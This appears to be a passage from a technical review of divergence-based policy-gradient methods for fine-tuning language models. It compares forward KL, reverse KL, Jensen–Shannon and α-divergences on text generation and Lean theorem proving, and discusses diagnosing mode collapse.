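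The experiments used texts of 40 tokens, so they can't show whether the advantage of JS-DPG grows on longer outputs. It might, because the ratio p/π varies more as texts get longer, which would hurt the forward KL much more than Jensen–Shannon. Suppose log(p/π) has a standard deviation of 1 over texts of 40 tokens, and the errors at different tokens are independent. At 4,000 tokens the standard deviation is 10, so a text one standard deviation above the mean has a ratio e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of a typical text.

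### An independent comparison of the two KLs

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) provide a check independent of the group that developed DPG. Their method steers a model while it generates. It extends many partial texts in parallel, drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones, using a learned "twist" function that predicts how well each partial text will turn out. For comparison, they also trained policies with KL-DPG, which minimizes the forward KL, and with PPO, which here minimizes the reverse KL to the same target.

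They used three tasks:

- In toxic stories, a 33-million-parameter model continues a story opening for 20 tokens. The target multiplies the reference probability by a classifier's probability that the text is toxic.
- In one-star reviews, GPT-2 medium writes 10 tokens after "I bought this". The target is built in the same way, with the probability of a one-star rating.
- In infilling, the small story model writes 15 tokens that have to lead into a given 10-token continuation.

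The first two targets are built from a classifier's probability with β = 1, so they favor high-scoring text much less strongly than the target in Go and colleagues' sentiment task, which raises the probability to the tenth power.

The measurements are also better suited to detecting collapse. Zhao and colleagues estimated the forward KL with exact samples from the target, which they could collect by rejection sampling for stories and reviews. Collecting 2,000 toxic stories took several hours, but the samples would still include parts of the target that the policy no longer produced. They also bounded log Z from above and below and used one estimate for all methods on a task, so an error in log Z would shift every method's KL by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

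| Task | Method | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | KL-DPG | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| Toxic stories | PPO | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |
| One-star reviews | KL-DPG | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.01 |
| One-star reviews | PPO | 1.04 ± 0.31 | 0.87 ± 0.20 |
| Infilling | KL-DPG | 13.27 ± 0.44 | 4.90 ± 0.03 |
| Infilling | PPO | 19.37 ± 0.41 | 14.07 ± 0.50 |

On the toxic stories, each method achieves the lower value of the divergence it minimizes, as expected. On the reviews, KL-DPG has the lower average for both forward and reverse KL. The difference in forward KL is clear, but the difference in reverse KL is less certain because PPO's results varied widely between its five seeds.

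The gap is largest on infilling, but there KL-DPG trained on exact samples from the target, whereas PPO learned only from its own samples. An exact target sample for infilling can be made by generating a 25-token text and treating its last 10 tokens as the given continuation. The result supports using the forward KL when target samples are available, but it gives little evidence about how the two divergences compare when a policy has to find good texts by itself.

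The version of the twist functions that Zhao and colleagues propose also minimizes a forward KL, separately for each length of partial text. Sampling directly from the model adjusted by these functions gave a forward KL of 1.07 on the stories and 0.47 on the reviews, both slightly better than KL-DPG. On infilling it did worse, at 8.87.

KL-DPG was competitive here with batches of only 100 texts, so the forward KL does not seem to train badly in general. One difference is that Zhao and colleagues searched for a learning rate for each method on the stories and reviews. The targets also differed. In a separate experiment, they used a strict toxicity threshold that resembles the rare-word filters on which KL-DPG struggled. The reference model might pass it only once in hundreds of thousands of texts, and they left it out of the comparison because training gets no signal until the first passing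 text appears. The two papers suggest that the forward KL works well when early batches already contain useful samples, and poorly when they almost never do.

The comparison includes neither Jensen–Shannon nor total variation, so it can't confirm the recommended default. Its texts are even shorter than 40 tokens. Its policies are add-ons that adjust the next-token probabilities of a fixed base model, and full fine-tuning may behave differently.

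### Evidence from larger models

A single search of preprints from 2025 onward returned eight results, none of which replicated the JS-DPG advantage on a larger model. The search could easily have missed a replication.

Recent papers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for related purposes. *DRIFT* (2026) uses it for distillation and justifies it as a balance between the two KLs. *DyJR* (2026) uses a penalty inspired by it to preserve diversity in reinforcement learning, with successful answers from earlier in training as the reference. Neither paper fits a policy to a fixed target with f-DPG.

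*DyJR* also warns that the bound on Jensen–Shannon, often cited as a reason it is safe, applies only to the divergence as a whole. A single sample's contribution, and its gradient, can still be arbitrarily large. In JS-DPG, the pseudo-reward for a text the policy underproduces has no upper limit. If a long text is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely under the target as under the policy, its pseudo-reward is about 99. That is far smaller than the forward KL's e¹⁰⁰, but it can still dominate a batch.

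The closest evidence for a model much larger than GPT-2 comes from Kruszewski and colleagues, who varied α between the two KL divergences on theorem proving.

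## Which divergence works: results on theorem proving and mathematical reasoning

Theorem proving is a good test of how much variety a divergence preserves. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can verify every attempt, so a user needs only one correct proof among many, and a hard theorem may require a proof that the model rarely writes. Kruszewski and colleagues used α-DPG to train a 7-billion-parameter model on this task. Models trained with low α solved the most theorems over 256 attempts, while those trained with high α succeeded most often on a single attempt. The difference between low and high α in theorems solved over 256 attempts is fairly well supported. The lead of low α over the untrained reference model and the best baselines is only a few theorems and could be chance.

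### The experiment

The proof assistant was Lean, and the reference model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which its developers had fine-tuned to write Lean code. Each theorem had a filter target, with Lean's check as the yes/no test. The theorems came from a set of about 10,000 solvable problems in the Lean Workbook dataset, with 200 held out for testing.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained one policy at each of 13 values of α, from 0 (forward KL) to 0.999 (close to reverse KL). Each training step used 512 proofs of up to 1,024 tokens, four for each of 128 theorems, and training ran for 200 steps. They compared these policies with seven baselines:

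- GRPO without a KL penalty, in a version that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation
- GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1)
- GPG, ReMax and RLOO, three other policy-gradient methods, also without a KL penalty
- pass@k training, which directly optimizes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds
- a GRPO variant that gives less likely proofs extra credit

For testing, each model wrote 256 proofs per theorem. If c of n proofs are correct, the estimated chance that k attempts include a correct one is

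pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@1 is therefore the share of proofs that are correct. With n = k = 256, pass@256 is the share of theorems for which the model found any correct proof.

### Precision and coverage

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Theorems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 173 |
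| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 175 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 174 |
| GRPO, credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 172 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 | 169 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 162 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 163 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 162 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 176 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 177 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 173 |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 173 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 172 |
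| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 172 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 | 165 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 167 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 163 |

The policy at α = 0.25 beats the reference model on both measures. Its precision is 8 points lower than GRPO's, but it solves 15 more theorems. At α = 0.999, the results are close to those of GRPO, RLOO and GPG, as expected, because the method becomes plain reward maximization near α = 1.

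Precision rises by only one point between α = 0 and 0.5, then by more than four between 0.5 and 0.9. The penalty on failing texts, 1/(1 − α), also grows slowly at low α and quickly near 1. A developer searching for a good α should therefore try values such as 0, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 before evenly spaced ones.

The best choice also depends on how many attempts the user can make. GRPO does much better than the reference model with a single attempt, but the reference model overtakes it at about 16 attempts. The α = 0.25 policy does better than the reference model at every number of attempts that Kruszewski and colleagues plot. It starts behind the variant that credits unlikely proofs but passes it at four attempts.

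At least one α-DPG policy matches or beats each baseline on both measures. This is good evidence for the method, but α-DPG had 13 chances to reach the frontier, while each baseline had one setting, except GRPO, which had two values of β.

None of the policies is close to the target on the test theorems, and even the most precise one fails on 28% of its attempts. A policy that matched the filter target would produce a correct proof every time on any theorem the reference model can prove at all, so it would have the highest precision and coverage. The trade-off between precision and coverage therefore comes from how the policies trained with each divergence fall short of the target.

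### A coverage lead of a few theorems

The α = 0.25 policy solved four more theorems (2 percentage points) than the reference model, three more (1.5 points) than GRPO with the strong penalty, and two more (1 point) than pass@k training.

In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Kruszewski and colleagues report how many theorems moved between difficulty classes during training, so the lead over the reference model can be checked. The α = 0.25 policy solved seven theorems that the reference model had missed and missed three that the reference model had solved. If each of those ten theorems were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time.

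The paper's own significance test is a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 200 theorems from the test set with replacement and recomputes the difference between two models on each draw. The results table highlights differences with p below 0.05. With the counts of seven and three, the lead over the reference model disappears or reverses in about 13% of draws, so it misses that threshold. The lead over pass@k training is even weaker. Even if the α = 0.25 policy had solved every theorem that pass@k training solved, plus two more, the first test would give p = 0.5.

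Other sources of noise make the lead less certain again:

- The paper reports one result for each setting. The policies at α = 0.96 and 0.97 had almost identical objectives, yet they solved 172 and 163 theorems.
- A theorem that a model proves once per 256 attempts on average counts as solved in only 63% of evaluations.
- α = 0.25 is the best of 13 settings on the same test set, which favors a lucky result.

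The evidence for a gap between the two ends of the range is stronger. The policy at α = 0.25 solved 177 theorems, and the policy at α = 0.999 solved 163. The published counts don't show which theorems both policies solved, but even the least favorable overlap gives p = 0.02. Together with the downward trend across the 13 settings, this is reasonable evidence that a high α reduces coverage.

### Which theorems training gains and loses

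Kruszewski and colleagues call a theorem easy for a model if at least 80% of its proofs are correct, medium if 20% to 80% are, hard if fewer than 20% are, and unsolved if none are. Their counts show where the coverage goes:

| Model | Theorems that became easy | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k training | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| α = 0.25 | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| α = 0.9 | 46 | 4 | 5 |
| α = 0.999 | 68 | 6 | 16 |
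| GPG | 72 | 3 | 14 |

The α = 0.25 and α = 0.999 policies newly solved almost the same number of theorems. Nearly all of the 14-theorem gap between their totals comes from 16 theorems that the reference model could prove and the α = 0.999 policy no longer could. Of these 16, 14 were hard for the reference model. A low α therefore seems to help by keeping rare proofs, and there is little sign that it finds more new ones.

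The paper illustrates the same pattern with GRPO, but its GRPO counts don't match its results table. The counts imply that GRPO solved 151 theorems, while the table implies 162. The reference model's easy class also has 56 theorems in the GRPO counts but 64 in the counts for the α-DPG policies, so the GRPO counts probably come from a separate evaluation. The counts for GPG match the results table and show a similar but smaller loss.

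### Variety within the proofs

Solving a theorem takes only one proof, so coverage says little about how varied the proofs are. To measure this, Kruszewski and colleagues counted the tactics and premises in the 256 proofs of each theorem. A tactic is a command that breaks a goal into simpler goals, and a premise is an existing result that the proof uses. They computed the entropy of each set of counts. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally common choices:

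| Model | Premise entropy | Equivalent premises | Tactic entropy | Equivalent tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.14 | 63 | 2.81 | 17 |
| Pass@k training | 4.27 | 72 | 2.84 | 17 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 3.94 | 51 | 2.67 | 14 |
| α = 0.25 | 3.87 | 48 | 2.65 | 14 |
| α = 0.9 | 3.47 | 32 | 2.34 | 10 |
| α = 0.999 | 2.54 | 13 | 1.57 | 5 |
| GRPO | 2.60 | 13 | 1.64 | 5 |

Models that produce more varied proofs generally have higher coverage and lower precision. Premise variety falls about fivefold from the reference model to the α = 0.999 policy, much more than coverage does. A model can lose most of its variety and still solve most theorems, because most theorems need only one reliable proof.

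The entropies appear to include failed proofs, so some of the reference model's variety comes from mistakes, which the filter target excludes. Entropy over correct proofs alone would measure more directly how well each policy preserved the target's mix of proofs.

The paper also compares 16 proofs of a single theorem from each of several models. All the proofs were already likely under the reference model, and the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof all 16 times. This is consistent with the view that training mostly reweights what the model can already do, but one theorem can't establish it.

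### What the baselines leave open

The most informative baseline is GRPO with β = 0.1, because its reward-tilted target is nearly the same as the filter target unless the reference model almost never succeeds. GRPO minimizes the reverse KL to the tilted target, while the α = 0 policy minimizes the forward KL to the filter target. Their results were still similar: GRPO reached a pass@1 of 60.7%, covered 174 theorems and had a premise entropy of 3.94, compared with 61.8%, 176 theorems and 3.90 for the α = 0 policy.

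This result fits poorly with Kruszewski and colleagues' explanation that reverse KL causes the lost diversity. It fits better with the drift expected at β = 0, the setting of the baselines with the lowest coverage. GRPO was tested only at β = 0 and 0.1, so tuning β might also give a trade-off as good as tuning α.

Pass@k training had less chance to change the model than the other methods. Its learning rate was half theirs, and each batch contained 32 proofs for each of 16 theorems. If it ran for 200 steps, as the paper states for all methods, it trained on 3,200 theorems, while α-DPG trained on 25,600 (counting repeats). Only two theorems became easy during its training. The variant that credits unlikely proofs used the same numbers of theorems and proofs per batch but the full learning rate, and its precision rose by 12 points.

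The run at α = 0 was also a weakened form of forward KL, because training capped large pseudo-rewards and estimated Z for each theorem from the same four proof attempts used for the update. Suppose the reference model proves a theorem once in 100 attempts. At the first step, a correct proof should have a weight of 100, but if it is the only success among the four attempts, the estimated Z is 1/4 and the weight is 4. Kruszewski and colleagues repeated the experiment with Z computed in advance from 128 reference samples and saw no clear advantage, but those runs still capped the pseudo-rewards.

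The paper acknowledges several limits. Without the cap, training is unstable at α of about 0.5 and below. The evidence comes from one model and one task. The results also don't show whether α changes which policy is best among those the model can represent, or changes the path that training takes. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training. If the final policy kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would matter.

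### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning as forward-KL fitting

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains on the reference model's correct answers, fits the filter target by forward KL without a policy gradient. Kruszewski and colleagues show that its gradient is the same as that of KL-DPG, up to a constant. The forward-KL gradient is

∇KL(p || π) = −E over x from p of ∇log π(x).

Importance sampling rewrites this as an average over the reference model:

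∇KL(p || π) = −E over x from a of (p(x)/a(x)) ∇log π(x).

For a filter target, p(x)/a(x) is b(x)/Z, which gives

∇KL(p || π) = −(1/Z) · E over x from a of b(x) ∇log π(x).

The factor b(x) removes the failing answers, and what remains is the ordinary training gradient on the passing ones.

With many prompts, the constant matters because each prompt has its own Z. Suppose a developer generates 100 proof attempts for each of two theorems, and the reference model succeeds on 50% of attempts at the easy theorem and 1% at the hard one. The training set then contains about 50 proofs of the easy theorem and one of the hard theorem. The average forward KL over prompts weights the two theorems equally, but ordinary fine-tuning gives the easy one about 50 times as much weight. Dividing each proof's weight by the number of accepted proofs for its theorem restores equal weight across theorems with at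 least one accepted proof.

KL-DPG also draws new samples from the current policy at every step, and these pass more often as training progresses. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning reuses a fixed set of samples and can overfit to it, as happened when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts containing "amazing".

The theorem-proving study doesn't include rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a baseline. It would be a useful one, since the reference model already succeeds on about 55% of its attempts and could supply correct proofs with little sampling. If fine-tuning on those proofs matched the α = 0 policy, developers who mainly want coverage would have little need for the policy-gradient version.

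### Targets built from a group of answers

Other recent methods also separate the target from the divergence, but they build a new target from each group of sampled answers. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, treat the K answers sampled for a prompt as if they were the only possible answers. Let π_b be the policy that generated them. The current policy's share of answer k is

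P_k proportional to π(x_k)/π_b(x_k),

with the shares summing to 1 over the K answers. At the moment of sampling, π equals π_b, so every answer has a share of 1/K. The target share at that moment is

w_k proportional to exp(R_k/τ),

where R_k is the reward and τ sets how sharply the target favors high rewards. Because the sum runs over only K answers, there is no Z to estimate. Training then lowers either the forward KL, KL(w || P), or the reverse KL, KL(P || w).

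Qu and colleagues show that, at the moment of sampling, the policy gradient of GRPO and similar methods is exactly the gradient that lowers the reverse KL to a target of this form. Each method's reward scaling determines τ. GRPO, for example, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which has the same effect as setting τ to that standard deviation.

All correct answers in a group start with equal shares, so with a yes/no reward the choice of KL changes only how much weight each problem gets in the first update on a batch. The first step of f-DPG on a filter target has the same property. With eight answers and τ set as in GRPO, the upward push on each correct answer is:

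| Correct answers among 8 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The forward KL puts almost twice as much weight as the reverse KL on a problem with one correct answer, and about a third as much on a problem with seven correct answers. It could therefore raise coverage just by shifting weight to harder problems. Within a problem, neither divergence favors a rare correct answer over a common one until further updates on the same batch have moved the policy away from π_b.

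α-DPG, by contrast, favors correct proofs that have become rarer than in the reference model, because its target stays fixed.

In an idealized setting, both approaches lead to the same distribution. Qu and colleagues prove that t rounds of exact updates to a starting policy π₀ give a distribution proportional to π₀(x)exp(tR(x)/τ), which is the reward-tilted target with β = τ/t. With a yes/no reward, this distribution approaches the filter target as t grows, so it keeps the starting model's relative probabilities of correct answers. In practice, sampling noise can make a correct answer rarer. Because each round starts from the current policy, the next target is based on that lower probability, and nothing restores the original one.

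The forward-KL version guarantees a minimum share for answers in the group. If the target gives an answer a share of at least m and the forward KL is at most D, the policy gives that answer a share greater than m·exp(−D/m − 1). For m = 0.4 and D = 0.1, that share is above 0.11. The guarantee doesn't cover correct answers that the policy failed to sample.

Qu and colleagues tested both versions on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry problems with images, using models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k than policy-gradient baselines with the same implied targets, along with more stable training and preserved diversity. They describe the forward-KL version as especially competitive.

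This agrees with α-DPG that forward KL helps coverage, but the effect on precision looks different. In the theorem-proving results, the low-α policies were about 8 points less precise than GRPO, while the listwise method improves on its baselines in both coverage and precision. The difference in targets may explain this. The listwise target moves with the policy, so precision can keep rising, whereas low-α training keeps correcting the mix of proofs toward a fixed target.

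### A negative result on training reward

*APO* (α-divergence preference optimization; Wang, 2025) varies the divergence continuously and finds almost no effect. The method also builds its target from a group of answers, giving each answer a share proportional to exp(A_k), where A_k is the reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a yes/no reward, this is the same target that GRPO implies in the listwise analysis.

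APO defines α in the opposite direction, so that 1 is the forward KL. Subtracting its values from 1 converts them to the convention used for α-DPG:

| Setting | α in APO | α in the α-DPG convention |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Range of the schedule | 0.9 to 0.35 | 0.1 to 0.65 |
| Values at which entropy collapsed | below about 0.3 | above about 0.7 |

The schedule is meant to start near the forward KL and move toward the reverse KL only when the policy is confident and improving. This resembles the gradual increase that Kruszewski and colleagues propose. The policy is confident when a few of the sampled answers hold most of the probability it assigns to the sample. Another version chooses α so that about half of the eight answers contribute effectively to each update.

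Wang trained Qwen3-1.7B on level 3 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem. The five runs used the fixed α, the two adaptive versions, forward KL alone, and GSPO, a method related to GRPO that uses whole-sequence probabilities. All five finished with an average training reward of about 0.6 to 0.7, and APO did not surpass GSPO. Wang concludes that the choice of divergence has limited effect on this task.

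A likely explanation is the algorithm itself. The published pseudocode makes one update per batch and then resets the comparison policy to the current one. Every update therefore happens at the moment of sampling, when α changes the weight of each problem but not the direction of its gradient. All eight answers also have equal shares then, so the measured confidence is always zero and the schedule leaves α at its starting value. The schedule could have an effect only if the actual code makes several updates per batch.

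The result is also compatible with the theorem-proving study, where pass@1 rose by only three points between α = 0 and 0.75. That range includes every setting in Wang's main runs. Average training reward measures precision on the training problems, and Wang reports no pass@k, so a difference in coverage like the one between α = 0.25 and 0.999 could go unnoticed.

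## Finding the cause when diversity or quality is lost

If a tuned model passes its test but keeps writing the same few texts, the target may contain little else, the model may be unable to represent the target, or the gradient may be too noisy for training to reach it. A different divergence can help with the last two problems, but it can't make a narrow target more diverse. Checking the target also takes the least compute, because it requires no training.

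### A target that is already narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the best policy under a KL-penalized reward is often collapsed, so better optimization only makes the collapse more complete. They start from the odds between two texts x and y in the reward-tilted target, which equal the reference model's odds times exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

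If the reference model gives two texts the same probability, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.01 makes the odds in favor of the higher-reward text e¹⁰, or about 22,026, to 1 under the target distribution. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the odds are about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1. A learned reward model seldom gives two equally good answers exactly the same score, so noise in the reward may be enough to produce such odds.

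*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every text that the reference model can write keeps some probability in the target. That probability is indeed above zero, but it can be too small to preserve diversity in practice, since a text with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will practically never be sampled.

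A higher reference probability can make up for a lower reward, but whether it does depends on β. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, two good outcomes had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model produced the lower-scoring one about 6.7 times as often as the other. The target gives them equal probability at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. At β = 0.15, the lower-scoring outcome is more likely under the target. At 0.10 the higher-scoring one is more likely, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. The policy had a separate logit for each of 100 outcomes, so it could represent all of these targets.

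With a yes/no reward, the target keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers at every β. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, the target has the same imbalance, and a perfect α-DPG fit would too.

Reversing the penalty to KL(a || π) doesn't correct the imbalance either. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the gradient of this objective is generally not a forward-KL gradient toward any fixed target, so the objective isn't necessarily mass-covering.

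A developer can check a tilted target with the same weighted batch of reference texts used to estimate the target's average reward. The developer merges duplicates, scales the weights to sum to 1, and divides 1 by the sum of the squared weights to get the effective number of different texts. For example, if a batch has 10,000 different texts with equal rewards, except for one that scores 0.1 higher, the effective number is still almost 10,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, that one text has 69% of the weight and the effective number is 2.1.

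The number can also be low because the batch contains too few of the target's texts. If it keeps growing with larger batches, the target is broader than it first appeared. For a filter target, one can look directly at how varied the passing texts are.

### Changing the target to restore variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the training algorithm alone and adjusts the reward. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold and replaces the reward of every text above it with

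r(z) + β log(a(z)/a(x)).

Here z is the text in the batch with the highest reference probability among those above the threshold. In the target formula, the new term cancels a(x), so all texts above the threshold get equal probability. The change in reward is small. A text with the same original reward as z but 1/15 of its reference probability gets a bonus of β ln 15, which is 0.027 at β = 0.01.

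They tested MARA by asking a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and giving it a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often and still learned the format.

This is fair evidence that the target matters, since MARA changed the target while keeping the same penalty strengths. But a narrow target can't be the whole explanation. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the untrained model was more likely to produce, and the rest settled on 2. The ordinary target also gives 1 a higher probability than 2, so something in the training must have moved the rest to 2.

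MARA's target also has the drawback that it gives all texts above the reward threshold the same probability, regardless of how likely they are under the reference model. An odd text that passes the threshold is then as probable as a fluent one, so the reward has to score odd texts below the threshold.

### Is the target or the divergence at fault?

Kruszewski and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They consider the filter target sound and blame the divergence. Training minimizes this divergence by gradient descent over policies that may not be able to match the target.

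The disagreement is partly about what counts as diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward samples have high probability, so a 15-to-1 split between two correct answers doesn't qualify. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep that split because they aim to preserve the reference model's mix of correct answers.

They also differ on how closely a language model can match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a target with more than one peak. A bell curve fitted by reverse KL settled on one peak, while one fitted by forward KL spread across the peaks. When the policy had a separate probability for each outcome, both directions fitted the target well. GX-Chen and colleagues consider large pretrained models similarly flexible.

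That may be too optimistic for filter targets. In theorem proving, the policy would have to estimate at every step how likely an unfinished proof is to succeed, and even a large model may do this badly.

A narrow target and the choice of divergence explain different cases of lost diversity. A narrow target explains why a policy with a graded reward and a small β collapses even when training works perfectly. It can't explain why coverage fell at high α in the theorem-proving experiment, because every α-DPG policy there had the same target. The divergence is the better explanation in that case, whether it changes the optimum or the path of training. The ICLR 2026 abstract by GX-Chen and colleagues is consistent with both explanations, since it describes the regularizer as determining the target's shape and also the divergence that training implicitly minimizes.

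Other researchers also blame the divergence. Li and colleagues, who developed DPH-RL, call the choice of divergence an overlooked way to improve training on verifiable rewards. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes GRPO's loss of diversity to the reverse KL, which it describes as reinforcing the first high-reward solution that training finds. This claim concerns the path of training, not the optimum of a policy that can represent the target.

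*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a policy toward a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty counteracts this only if the developer tunes it carefully. This is consistent with the collapse seen in runs with no penalty. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome. The result has the same form as KL-DPG's pseudo-reward, P(x)/π(x), with the reward as the unnormalized score P(x). If each update treats this ratio as fixed, the method uses forward KL to fit the policy to a target distribution proportional to the reward.

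### A policy that cannot represent the target

A two-token example shows what happens when no policy can match the target. The target produces AA half the time and BB half the time. The policy draws both tokens independently, each with probability q of being A, so it produces AA with probability q², BB with probability (1 − q)², and an invalid text (AB or BA) with probability 2q(1 − q). The best q depends on the divergence:

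| Divergence | Best q | AA | BB | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Reverse KL | 1 (or 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Total variation | 0.71 (or 0.29) | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Jensen–Shannon, first optimum | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Jensen–Shannon, second optimum | 1 (or 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(For the values in parentheses, the shares of AA and BB swap.)

The forward KL equals −ln 2 − ln q − ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5. The reverse KL is infinite whenever the policy can produce AB or BA, so it is finite only at q = 0 or q = 1.

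When q is at least 0.5 and AA is below its target share of 50%, the total variation distance equals the invalid share, 2q(1 − q), which falls as q rises. AA reaches 50% at q = √0.5, or about 0.71. Beyond that point, the excess of AA grows faster than the invalid share falls, so the distance rises.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, as defined earlier, has the same value at q = 0.5 and at a single mode, 1.5 ln(4/3) or about 0.43. Between q = 0.5 and q = 1 it rises to a peak at about q = 0.87. Small gradient steps that start below the peak lead to the even mix, and those that start above it lead to AA alone. Two runs with the same target and divergence can end very differently if their reference models differ.

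The α-divergences switch between the two outcomes at α = 0.5. For this target and policy,

D_α(π || p) = [1 − 0.5^(1−α) · (q^(2α) + (1 − q)^(2α))] / (α(1 − α)).

The best policy has q = 0.5, an even mix, when α is below 0.5 and produces a single mode when α is above 0.5. At α = 0.5, the sum in the inner parentheses is 1 for every q, so all values of q are equally good. In this example, no value of α makes an intermediate mix better than both the even mix and the single mode.

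A more capable policy removes the problem. If the second token can depend on the first, the policy can copy the first token, and all the divergences have the same optimum, AA and BB at 50% each. The corresponding test on a real model is to train a larger policy with the same target and divergence, or to update all the parameters if the first run updated only a small add-on. If the missing texts return, the original policy was probably too limited.

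Another test is to train the policy without the policy gradient. If rejection sampling doesn't take too much compute, the developer can use it to collect many texts from the target and fine-tune on them in the ordinary way. If the policy still fails often, despite plenty of data and no overfitting, it probably can't represent the target well. A good result suggests that the original run had a noisy gradient or took a poor optimization path.

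### A gradient that is too noisy

Go and colleagues separated the effects of noise from those of limited capacity by choosing a target that the policy could match exactly. The target was the original GPT-2 small, and the policy was a copy further trained on film reviews. The two models have the same architecture, so some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the target.

Averaged over three seeds, RKL-DPG, TV-DPG and JS-DPG moved quickly and steadily toward the target. KL-DPG moved toward it slowly in forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, but away from it in total variation. Go and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of KL-DPG's pseudo-rewards. This result is clearer evidence about the effect of noise than the rare-word tasks are, because an exact solution exists, the target gives every text nonzero probability, and the normalizing constant Z is 1.

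RKL-DPG lost a lot of entropy early in the run, then recovered and covered the rest of the target. A developer who stopped at the low point might have concluded that the target was narrow or the model too small, so it makes sense to check whether entropy is still changing before looking for another cause. Recovery isn't certain, though. In Dymetman's small example, a policy that could match its target still collapsed under reverse KL at the strongest settings.

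When Go and colleagues varied the training setup for the word "amazing", larger batches reduced KL-DPG's variance but didn't close the gap to the other versions. At the start of training, even a batch of 2,048 contains only two texts with the word on average, so the gradient still depends heavily on a few samples.

The same runs tested two other possible sources of error. Subtracting a baseline helped every version and helped RKL-DPG most, probably because the texts it overproduces get very large negative pseudo-rewards. Replacing the estimate of Z with its true value made no significant difference, so errors in the estimate don't explain why KL-DPG fell behind.

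To check for gradient noise without a full training run, the developer can freeze the policy, compute the gradient on two independent batches and compare the directions. If the directions differ greatly, larger batches, a baseline or a divergence with smaller extreme pseudo-rewards may help. Capping the pseudo-rewards also reduces noise, but it weakens the push toward texts that the policy now rarely generates. Similar directions don't rule out a problem, because both batches can miss the same part of the target distribution.

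### Raising α during training

These tests may not show whether a high α loses diversity because its best policy is narrow or because training takes a bad path. To distinguish the two, Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually from a low value, but they leave the experiment for future work. If the resulting policy is more diverse than one trained at the high α throughout, that would suggest the training path is the cause. If both policies end with the same coverage, the optimum for that kind of policy is the more likely cause.

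In the two-token example, the result depends on which policy is optimal. At a low α, training leads to q = 0.5. Once α passes 0.5, the even mix changes from the best choice to the worst. Any small imbalance then grows until the policy produces only AA or only BB, as it would have if α had been high from the start. With the more capable policy, the correct mix stays optimal at every α, so any loss of variety would have to come from the training.

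The comparison needs a fair amount of training at the final α. A policy that has just reached it may be diverse only because it hasn't had time to collapse. Running both policies until their entropy and coverage stop changing would reduce this problem. Lowering α again at the end would also help. In the two-token example, this restores the even mix as long as the policy still produces both tokens often enough to learn from.

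### When the reward is wrong

A policy can match its target perfectly and still write bad texts, because the target includes the reward's errors. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. On an easy prompt, 10% of the reference model's answers are correct and 1% are wrong but accepted, so 9% of the answers in the filter target are wrong. On a hard prompt, only 0.1% are correct and the same 1% are wrong but accepted, so 91% of the answers in the target are wrong. A policy that matches the target would have a measured pass rate of 100% on both prompts.

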